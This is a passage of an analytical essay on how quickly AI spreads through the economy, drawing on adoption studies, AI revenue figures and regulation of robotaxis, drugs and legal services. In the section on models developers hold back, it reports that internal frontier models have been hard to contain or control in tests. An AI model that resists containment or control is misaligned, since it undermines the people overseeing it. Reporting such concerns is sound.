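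Unlike an immigrant, an AI can't sign a contract, own a company, hold a licence, or face a lawsuit or prison in its own name under present law, so a person or company has to act and take legal responsibility for it. This is a small obstacle for a software business whose owner accepts responsibility, but a larger one in surgery or auditing, where clients and regulators expect a qualified person to answer for each case. Greater intelligence alone would not remove this obstacle, though legislators could change the rules.

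Immigrants also enter jobs that employers designed for people, so they can use the same doors, attend the same meetings and ask a colleague for help. Better AI would remove much of this advantage over AI in office work, since a system that could use ordinary software and join calls would need few special arrangements. For physical work, it would also need a suitable body.

Yet giving AI a person's job may waste much of what it can do. An AI that can draft a contract in a minute saves little time if the contract then waits a week for each of five approvals. The mill in Taftville had a similar problem when it used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. Drop-in workers could spread within years and at first raise output mainly by doing existing jobs more cheaply, with the larger gains coming only after firms redesign the work.

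## Does a more valuable technology spread faster?

Employers would hurry to take on drop-in workers only if they gained enough by it. Economists have studied adoption since the 1950s, and the classic studies found a strong link between the size of the gain and the speed of adoption. This favours the rapid view if AI turns out to be unusually valuable. The studies also found that the cost of switching slows adoption, and that cost may be high for AI.

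### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate adoption curve to each US state and to smaller farming districts, then looked for what made the starting dates, speeds and ceilings differ.

Hybrid seed yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more bushels from it. At 20 percent, a farm with 100 acres that had yielded 50 bushels each would gain 1,000 bushels a year, while a farm with 20 acres that had yielded 20 bushels each would gain only 80. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that yield per acre and acres of corn per farm explained much of the difference in how fast areas switched. Farmers switched fastest in and around Iowa. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota adoption had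 levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, because hybrids weren't profitable on the worst land.

Farmers in the South started planting hybrid corn late partly because no good hybrids were available to them. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and seed companies began where the market was largest. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. AI companies have a similar reason to adapt their products first for the customers who will pay most, so people in some occupations may wait years for a system that suits their work.

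A large gain is also easier to notice. Yields vary with soil and weather, so a farmer needs several trials to detect a small advantage. In the simplest statistical case, an advantage twice as large takes a quarter as many trials to detect. Farmers did experiment with hybrid seed, and almost none planted all their corn with it the first time.

Griliches predicted that whenever farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, a closer look would show that the change was less profitable than it appeared. Patel similarly infers from low spending on AI that the models can't yet do the work. But this reasoning can explain away any case of slow adoption. Griliches also admitted that poor land and poor farmers usually went together, which made it hard to separate low profits from a lack of money or education. The western edge of the Corn Belt was a useful exception, because farmers there weren't especially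 poor but still adopted slowly.

### Mansfield's twelve innovations

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, asked the same question about industry, using twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing. On average, half the firms in an industry took five to ten years to begin using an innovation, according to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. Mansfield's *Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (1965) puts the main result in a simple form:

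1/T = a + 0.121p − 0.0062s

T is the number of years it takes for the share of major firms using the innovation to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Profitability, p, is the time in which firms normally required an investment to pay for itself, divided by the time the innovation took. If p is 2, the innovation paid for itself twice as fast as firms required. The initial investment, s, is a percentage of the firm's total assets, and a is a constant for each industry.

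For railways, a was −0.134. If an innovation costs a railway 0.5 percent of its assets, adoption takes about 23 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent when p is 1.5, and less than ten years when p is 2. If the innovation with p at 2 costs 5 percent of assets instead, the climb takes about 13 years. The industry also matters, since the innovation that takes 23 years to spread on the railways would take only about nine in brewing.

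The formula fits the twelve innovations with a correlation of 0.997. But it has six fitted numbers, one for each industry plus the two coefficients, which makes a close fit to twelve cases less impressive. Metcalfe adds that profitability changes as a technology spreads. Suppliers improve the product by learning from its users, and makers of the older technology often improve theirs in response. A technology may therefore be valuable partly because it has already spread.

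Mansfield's result on investment suggests that some uses of AI will spread faster than others. A chatbot subscription costs a firm a tiny share of its assets, while rebuilding a claims department around AI could cost a large share. Even if both paid for themselves equally quickly, the subscription should spread faster. Firms also take time to extend a technology after first buying it. Metcalfe reports that, of 30 railways Mansfield studied, more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives.

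### When it pays to wait

A profitable technology can still be worth postponing if it is getting cheaper. Suppose switching to an AI system costs $1 million now or $500,000 in a year. A firm that would gain $400,000 a year from the system should wait, because it gives up $400,000 and saves $500,000. A firm that would gain $2 million a year should switch now, because waiting would leave it $1.5 million worse off.

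Ignoring interest, a firm is better off waiting a year to adopt a technology whenever the annual gain from using it is smaller than the coming year's fall in its price. If the price keeps halving every year and the gains last for many years, firms should switch at very different times.

| Annual gain from switching | Best time to switch | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Now | $1 million |
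| $400,000 | After one year | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | After three years | $125,000 |
| $10,000 | After six years | About $16,000 |

Adoption in this example takes six years even though every firm is well informed and nobody resists. It would start sooner if the technology improved more slowly. If the price were going to fall by only 10 percent in the first year, the firm gaining $400,000 would switch at once. Rapid progress in AI could therefore lead some firms to delay adopting it while those with the most to gain go ahead anyway.

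Competition makes waiting more expensive. If the firm gaining $400,000 would also lose $300,000 a year in profit to rivals that had already switched, waiting a year would cost it $700,000, so it should switch now.

How much this matters for AI depends on which costs a firm can't recover. A firm that pays for a model by the month can switch to a better one later, so it has little reason to delay subscribing. It has more reason to delay retraining staff and redesigning work, because that spending would be wasted if an AI arrived that could fill a worker's role without those changes. Firms could therefore buy AI early but reorganise around it late.

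### Who has to gain

A technology can be worth a great deal to society but very little to the person who decides whether to buy it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that 17 industrial innovations had a median return of 56 percent a year to society, but only 25 percent to the firms that introduced them. Those figures concern innovators, but buyers can face a similar gap. For example, an AI system might cost a hospital $1 million a year and save employers $5 million by getting patients back to work sooner. If the hospital earns its money from appointments, it would pay for the system and also lose income because patients needed fewer appointments. The hospital would have no reason to buy the system unless an insurer or a government shared some of the gain with it.

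The person who decides whether to adopt a technology also has to be able to see the gain. In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel raised a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive. Managers could also overlook a real gain. If AI saves each of 500 employees ten minutes a day, the firm gains more than 80 hours of work a day, but the gain doesn't appear in the budget, and the employees may just use the time to work at a slower pace.

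People who expect to lose from a change may be able to stop it, even if it would benefit everyone else. Mansfield mentions that some local branches of the painters' union refused to use the spray gun. A department head whose pay and standing depend on how many people they manage has a similar reason to find fault with an AI system, and licensing laws give some professions a formal say in whether one is used. A more valuable technology can meet stronger resistance if much of its value comes from replacing the people whose cooperation it needs.

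### AI revenue as a measure of value

The value of AI to its users is hard to observe, so both sides look at what customers pay for it. Anthropic's revenue has been central to this argument because it has grown so fast. The table shows the company's annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is the recent pace of sales extended over a year.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About $100 million |
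| End of 2024 | About $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 to 10 billion |
| April 2026 | More than $30 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion |

The first three figures come from Amodei's interview with Patel. The April figure is from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026), and the October figure is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is far above the revenue it has received. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

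Patel infers the models' capability by comparing the AI labs' revenue with wages. In the December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about ten thousand times smaller. He expected the models to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

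Amodei pays more attention to the growth rate. In the interview he said he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Even in his slow case, the industry earns in the low hundreds of billions by 2028, and a "country of geniuses" then takes two more years to bring in trillions. He guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would slow somewhat in 2026. It had not slowed by October, when the run rate was higher than the $61 billion or so that tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion would have produced.

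The 2026 figures have moved the forecasts closer to Amodei's. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, that figure would have to grow about 2.4 times a year. Anthropic's revenue was still growing faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but its quarterly growth had slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent in the previous quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

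Dwarkesh Patel's inference about capability is harder to judge. When he spoke to Amodei, he put total human wages at about $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about 1/5,600 of that at the end of 2025 and about 1/620 ten months later. The gap has narrowed quickly but is still enormous, so anyone who found the comparison persuasive in 2025 could still find it persuasive now.

However, revenue may understate how much work AI does. If AI work sold for a tenth of the human wage, AI could replace all $50 trillion of human labour and bring in only $5 trillion. At that price, $100 billion of revenue would represent $1 trillion of human work, or 2 percent of wages. Competition can also cut revenue without reducing use. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. But revenue can also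 overstate AI's benefit. Some spending pays for experiments that firms will abandon, and AI agents use more computing than chatbots do, so a customer's bill can rise faster than the benefit.

The totals also do not show whether customers are spending more because the models have improved or because organisations are catching up with what the models could already do. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives a "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Data on sales to customers who stayed with the same model would help separate the two explanations.

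Large firms have started buying AI. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic in the previous year. But $100,000 is roughly the cost of employing one office worker, and many of these firms employ tens of thousands of people.

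Anthropic has been more cautious in its spending commitments than Amodei has been in his forecast. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its agreed spending, nearly all of it on computing, by the end of 2030. This averages about $106 billion a year, only about a third more than the October run rate. The company can sign more contracts later, so the figure doesn't show what it expects to earn. But it fits Amodei's statement that he is less sure how fast AI will spread than how fast it will improve.

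### When years became months

In emergencies, industries have changed much faster than Mansfield's railways did. American factories made more than three million cars in 1941. In February 1942 the government halted civilian car production, and carmakers turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. US production of military aircraft rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to about 96,000 in 1944.

A carmaker that held back would still have shared in the victory, so the value of winning the war doesn't fully explain this speed. The government also gave each company its own reasons to take on war work. It paid for many of the new factories and machine tools, and its contracts often covered a manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee. It stopped civilian production too, so a carmaker that waited would have had an idle plant.

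Even so, unfamiliar work took years to master. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, but the plant made few aircraft in 1942. Ford's methods suited an unchanging product, and the air force kept changing the bomber's design. The plant did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

Covid-19 vaccines came even faster. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. The year and a half that Amodei cited as slow diffusion was very fast by the standards of medicine.

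Governments again took over much of the risk. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators authorised it. Other companies received public money for development as well. Manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Large trials were still needed, but they finished quickly, in part because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups.

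Both efforts also began with much already in place. The carmakers already had engineers, trained workers and suppliers, and the vaccine developers could draw on decades of research into messenger RNA and years of work on related coronaviruses. Counting only the months after the emergency began leaves out most of the preparation.

A firm adopting AI usually has no guaranteed buyer, no government covering its losses and no ban on carrying on as before. Its goal is also vaguer. An air force can count bombers and vaccine researchers can count infections, but an insurer that wants to "use AI" must first work out which parts of its business to change. People could also get a vaccine dose in a few minutes and go back to the same job, whereas AI is often most useful when the job itself changes.

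Even COVID-19 vaccines didn't reach everyone quickly. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but in low-income countries fewer than a tenth had, mainly because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. In the United States, where the vaccines were free and plentiful, about a quarter of the population still hadn't received a dose.

A government could create similar conditions for particular uses of AI, such as defending power grids against cyberattacks, by paying for the work and setting a deadline. Doing this for the whole economy would be much harder. Wartime planners could concentrate on a limited list of weapons and supplies, and most people accepted the disruption because they expected it to end.

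## How do regulation, liability and public resistance change the pace?

In wartime and during the pandemic, governments sped up industry partly by taking on its risks. In ordinary times, rules more often slow a technology down, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as one reason to expect AI to take decades to spread. How long a rule delays AI depends largely on whether a better system could satisfy it or the rule would apply no matter how good the system was.

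### Five kinds of rule

Companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell some products, such as drugs and many medical devices. Better AI could help a company design a product that passes and prepare the paperwork faster, but the company would still have to wait to see how the product affects patients.

Licensing laws reserve some work for qualified people, and an AI would not get a licence just by becoming more capable. Developers can also be sued over advice their products give. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her medication.

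Liability rules decide who pays for errors. Better AI makes fewer errors and so leads to fewer claims, but automation concentrates the claims that remain. If driverless cars injure 20 people in a city where human drivers would have injured 100, one company may face all 20 claims, whereas the 100 would have been spread across many drivers and insurers. Firms also struggle to insure a risk when nobody knows whom a court would hold responsible, and better AI doesn't remove that uncertainty.

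Data rules limit which data developers can train models on and which data customers can share. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. The delay was short because OpenAI could meet the demands by changing its product. A hospital that is not allowed to send records to an outside company has a harder problem. Running the model on its own computers would solve part of it, but the developer would still need permission to train on the records.

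Some laws require a person to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Suppose a clinician spends 50 minutes preparing a case and 10 deciding it. AI that did the preparation instantly would let the clinician decide six times as many cases, but further improvements in the AI would not raise that number unless they also made deciding quicker.

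Narayanan and Kapoor support regulating high-stakes uses of AI, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they criticise laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. Such laws give firms little reason to develop intermediate forms of oversight, such as having people check a sample of decisions. They also think it may be a mistake to class a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk, because using AI to read a scanned form carries very different dangers from using it to reject a claim.

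### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. A person had to steer for the other 50 miles or so, far too many for a car with nobody in it. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

| Date | Step | What had mainly held it up |
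|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a human driver to the public in Phoenix, Arizona | Technology |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours | Technology and permits |
| July 2026 | Zoox, owned by Amazon, wins the first US exemption for commercial use of a car without manual controls | Federal vehicle standards |
| August 2026 | California approves Waymo's expansion to 18 counties | Technology and permits |
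| Not yet | Driverless taxi service in New York and Washington, D.C. | State and city law |

Arizona's governor had welcomed tests of self-driving cars since 2015, so the eleven-year delay between the start of Google's project and public service in Phoenix was mostly technical. The cause of delay in California is harder to judge, because the state required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and charging passengers, but San Francisco's streets are also more difficult to drive than a Phoenix suburb's.

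Federal standards added a different kind of delay because they were written for cars with human drivers. A car without a manual brake pedal could not meet them, however good its driving software was. According to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026), an exemption from the standards lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The regulator also plans to drop the brake pedal rule and other requirements that make sense only for human drivers.

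Where the law allows robotaxis, they have spread quickly from a small base. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in late October and had provided 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, up 50 percent in a year. Yet the Alphabet division that includes Waymo brought in only 0.29 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter.

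Permission from regulators has not removed every obstacle to Waymo's expansion. The company stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and it said it would enter its new Californian counties gradually. In the third quarter its cars drove 48 percent of their miles in the state without a passenger, up from 41 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas.

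An accident can also shut one company out of a market while a competitor keeps operating. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

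The delay in New York is now mainly legal. State law requires a licensed driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis operate outside New York City, but drivers' groups opposed the plan and she withdrew it in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature (Newsmax, *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion*, 2026). Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of the year and still did not get everything they wanted, according to Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). Much of that money seems to have gone to Uber's campaign about car insurance, so the total overstates the effort behind robotaxis. Waymo is still trying, and in September it backed a new campaign group (Jefferson, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, 2026).

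Waymo has tested cars with human drivers in Washington, D.C., for more than two years. A bill before the city council would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, capped at 800 across all companies. It failed in committee on a 3–3 vote on 12 November 2026, as FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reports.

Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the technology was still being tested and the city should not be a "guinea pig". There was already good evidence on safety by then. Ibrahim's opinion piece in favour of the bill, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, cites a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Another member who voted against the bill, Zachary Parker, worried about existing jobs. Better technology can address safety objections, but it strengthens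 objections about jobs, because a robotaxi that works everywhere replaces more drivers.

Driverless trucks may face a similar dispute. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and lawsuits as the trucks move from testing to deployment.

### Medical devices and drugs

Approval is a smaller obstacle for AI medical devices than for drugs. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. For nearly all of them, the maker got clearance by showing that the device was about as safe and effective as one already on the market. This route often takes only months and may not require a new clinical trial.

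Regulators require more evidence for a device with no close predecessor. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. It then took almost three years to work out how to pay for this kind of test, and American doctors got a dedicated billing code only in 2021.

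Software can also reach patients without FDA authorisation, as Epic's first sepsis tool did. An approval process would have slowed its spread, but independent testing might have found its flaws before so many hospitals relied on it. Hospitals might trust later tools more readily if regulators kept flawed ones off the market.

The FDA's review is a small part of the delay in bringing a new drug to market. The agency aims to decide on a standard application within about a year of receiving it, and within eight months if the drug has priority. If development takes 12 years in all, an instant decision would save about one of them. Trials take far longer than the review because researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results.

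AI could shorten trials by finding better drugs, because researchers can detect a larger benefit with fewer patients. But detecting rare harms would still take many patients. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Regulators could accept smaller trials and monitor patients after approval, which would get the drug to people sooner but expose more of them to unknown risks.

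Amodei's main worry about regulation concerns drugs. He told Patel that AI will greatly speed up drug discovery and "the pipeline will get jammed up". For example, if an agency can review 50 drugs a year and companies submit 150, the queue grows by 100 a year. After three years, 300 drugs are waiting, and the queue will take six years to clear. The agency could hire more reviewers or use AI to help them, but companies would also compete for patients and hospitals to run the trials that come before review.

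Amodei thinks the present system of drug regulation suits an era of drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that regulators should be less demanding when a drug is clearly safe and effective. But someone first has to show that a drug is safe and effective, and many that look good in the laboratory fail in human trials. His argument will be much stronger if drugs designed with AI pass their trials far more often.

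### Legal services

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that AI won't lower the price of legal work by default, even though lawyers work mainly with text. Their reasons are licensing rules, the way opponents respond to each other, and the time that judges and clients need.

They use debt collection lawsuits to show the harm licensing can do. More than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a checkbox form for responding, but one box asks about "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to protect it from prosecution for practising law without a licence. A federal judge granted the protection, but an appeals court threw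 out the order because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. An AI system could give the same help very cheaply but would face the same legal uncertainty.

Licensing hasn't stopped people from asking general chatbots for legal help, however. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that detected signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. A vague ban may therefore mainly deter organisations that would build carefully tested tools specifically for legal help, while people keep using chatbots that weren't designed for it.

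The case Kalish discusses could change this. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a woman's use of ChatGPT to try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that the insurer attributes at least 44 filings to the chatbot, including one that cited a nonexistent case. OpenAI replied in May that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Sawicki's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Misuse Is Users' Responsibility* (2026). The case was still pending in October. If OpenAI loses, developers may limit what their chatbots say about the law, and people could lose help they already use.

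Even without licensing rules, cheaper legal work might not make legal outcomes cheaper. Suppose each side in a lawsuit pays $100,000 for 20 documents, and AI halves the cost of each document. If both sides respond by filing 40, they spend as much as before, neither gains an advantage, and the judge has twice as much to read. Better AI doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse.

Curl and colleagues point out that when documents became digital, lawyers could search them faster but had far more to search, and each side could demand or hand over huge quantities to raise the other's costs. Average spending on major lawsuits at the largest US companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. That rise could have other causes, and Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence on digitisation is limited. Their argument also doesn't apply to work without an opponent,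 such as writing a will.

AI could spread quickly through the legal profession but change little for clients. Competition gives lawyers a strong reason to adopt whatever the other side is using. But Curl and colleagues cite one forecast that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, and only human judges can decide most of those cases.

States have responded in opposite ways to calls for reform. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses it authorised under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment and received only 20 complaints, but tightened its entry requirements after lobbying by lawyers and business groups. The number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11 over the same period.

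### Rules that speed adoption up

A rule can also remove a reason to delay adoption. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US electronic signatures law of 2000, which made electronic signatures and records legally valid. Companies no longer had to worry that a court would reject a contract because nobody had signed it on paper, an assurance that developers could not have provided by improving their software.

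Their other example is small drones. Before 2016, an American business needed an individual exemption and a licensed pilot to fly one. The Federal Aviation Administration then set general rules and created a simpler certificate for drone operators. Registrations and commercial uses rose rapidly, although drones were also getting better and cheaper.

Some legislators want to settle the rules for AI before it arrives. An Ohio bill would require robotaxi companies to carry $1 million in insurance and make owners responsible for traffic violations, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. A lawyer quoted in the article supports the bill but objects that injured people might have to prove that a car's design was faulty. He would prefer strict liability, under which the owner or manufacturer pays without such proof. Either rule would clarify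 companies' liability, but strict liability would make each accident more expensive for them and might also make the public more accepting of the cars.

Regulators can also open a profession to AI. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved an AI-based law firm in 2025, which has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026).

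China has set national targets for adoption. The "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, calls for new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Under the plan, China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

The plan doesn't define what those percentages are shares of, so meeting them wouldn't necessarily mean near-complete integration within five years. Its category of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars and household appliances with AI built in. If officials count people who own such a device, China could meet the target largely through people replacing their old phones. The target is closer to a measure of access or use than of intensity, so China could reach it without AI doing much of the country's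 work. The plan may still speed up adoption, because local officials and state-owned firms have reason to show progress towards a national goal, though this also gives them reason to buy AI that their staff barely use.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

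In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A postponement lets firms use AI with fewer obligations for longer, but a cautious bank that wants to know what the standards will require may wait longer before buying an AI system.

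The United States has no comparable federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a bipartisan package passed the House science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the package, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside review. Companies that only use other firms' AI would have much lighter duties.

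As of 4 December, none of the three major proposals for regulating advanced AI models had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would change the pace most, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do for a new drug. Unlike a rule for hospitals or taxis, this would delay every use of a new model at once. It would not affect models already on sale, which many firms have yet to use fully.

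### Models that developers hold back

Developers may also decide not to release a model. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

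When an AI company keeps its best models to itself, even customers who are eager to buy and legally free to do so can't use them. Most of the argument about diffusion leaves this limit out, with one side blaming slow uptake on weak models and the other on slow organisations. If companies do withhold their best models, the gap between what AI can do and what it does in the economy will widen, and neither weak models nor slow organisations will be the cause.

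It is unclear how long such restraint would last. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither promised to withhold its models indefinitely. Both have competitors that might release a similar model, and both have large spending commitments to pay for. Progress on safety would remove this delay, but more capable models without such progress could lengthen it.

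### Does competition wear the rules down?

Amodei doubts that regulation will keep valuable uses of AI from people in rich countries for long. He told Patel that it is hard for the regulatory system to stop the best available product when there is a lot of money to be made from it. His example is the sale of advanced chips to China, which he wants to limit. He says that nearly everyone in Congress supports limits in principle, but that the sales go ahead because so much money depends on them.

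Amodei is also fairly relaxed about laws on chatbots. When Patel raised a Tennessee bill that would make it an offence to train AI to provide emotional support, Amodei called it "dumb". But he said the vast majority of such bills don't pass, and officials often interpret the ones that do in a way that limits the damage. He worries more that people in developing countries, where markets work less well, may not get cures even after they exist.

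Some evidence supports this view. Curl and colleagues note that Uber and Airbnb broke local rules, paid the fines and grew so popular that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise them. Cities and states also watch one another, and supporters of the Washington bill warned that Maryland or Virginia would get robotaxis first. They lost the vote, though. A robotaxi company also can't easily copy Uber's approach, because police can see and impound a car with no driver.

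Nuclear power is the clearest case of restrictions that lasted. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters decided by 50.5 to 49.5 percent not to switch it on, and it has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a year after an energy crisis had pushed electricity prices to record levels, while neighbouring France was getting about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent in 2024.

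Public fear only partly explains the slow spread of nuclear power. New reactors in Europe and the United States have cost far more than their builders expected, and researchers disagree about how much of the extra cost comes from safety rules. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, so they could do without it. A country that rejected AI might find the loss of income harder to bear if AI proved as valuable as the rapid view predicts.

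Genetically modified crops show that a ban on using a technology can last without keeping out its products. More than 90 percent of the corn that American farmers plant is genetically modified, but farmers in the European Union may grow only one such crop, a type of corn, and most don't. Yet Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its animals. AI services cross borders more easily than soya, so if a country restricted AI in its own offices, its firms might buy work done with AI in places that allowed it.

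Widespread opposition to AI hasn't stopped people from using it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned, but ChatGPT's audience kept growing. General unease seems to matter most when an organised group expects to lose something and a public body has to give permission, as with the taxi drivers of New York and Washington. Residents who object to data centres are in a similar position, because developers usually need local permission to build.

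Resistance will probably affect some uses of AI far more than others. A firm can let its accountants use AI without outside permission, so voters and rival professions would have no obvious chance to stop it. A robotaxi service, a new drug or an AI judge needs a public decision, which could come years after the technology works.

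## How widely and how intensively is AI used in 2026?

Most people can use AI at work without a public decision, so statistics on its use mainly reflect the choices of workers and firms. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on who answers the survey and what counts as use. Measures of intensity are far lower. AI assists in only about 6 percent of US work hours.

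### How many people use AI

OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are about one in seven people worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Adding the two totals would count many people twice, and a monthly total includes people who opened the app only once that month. Neither total separates work from private use.

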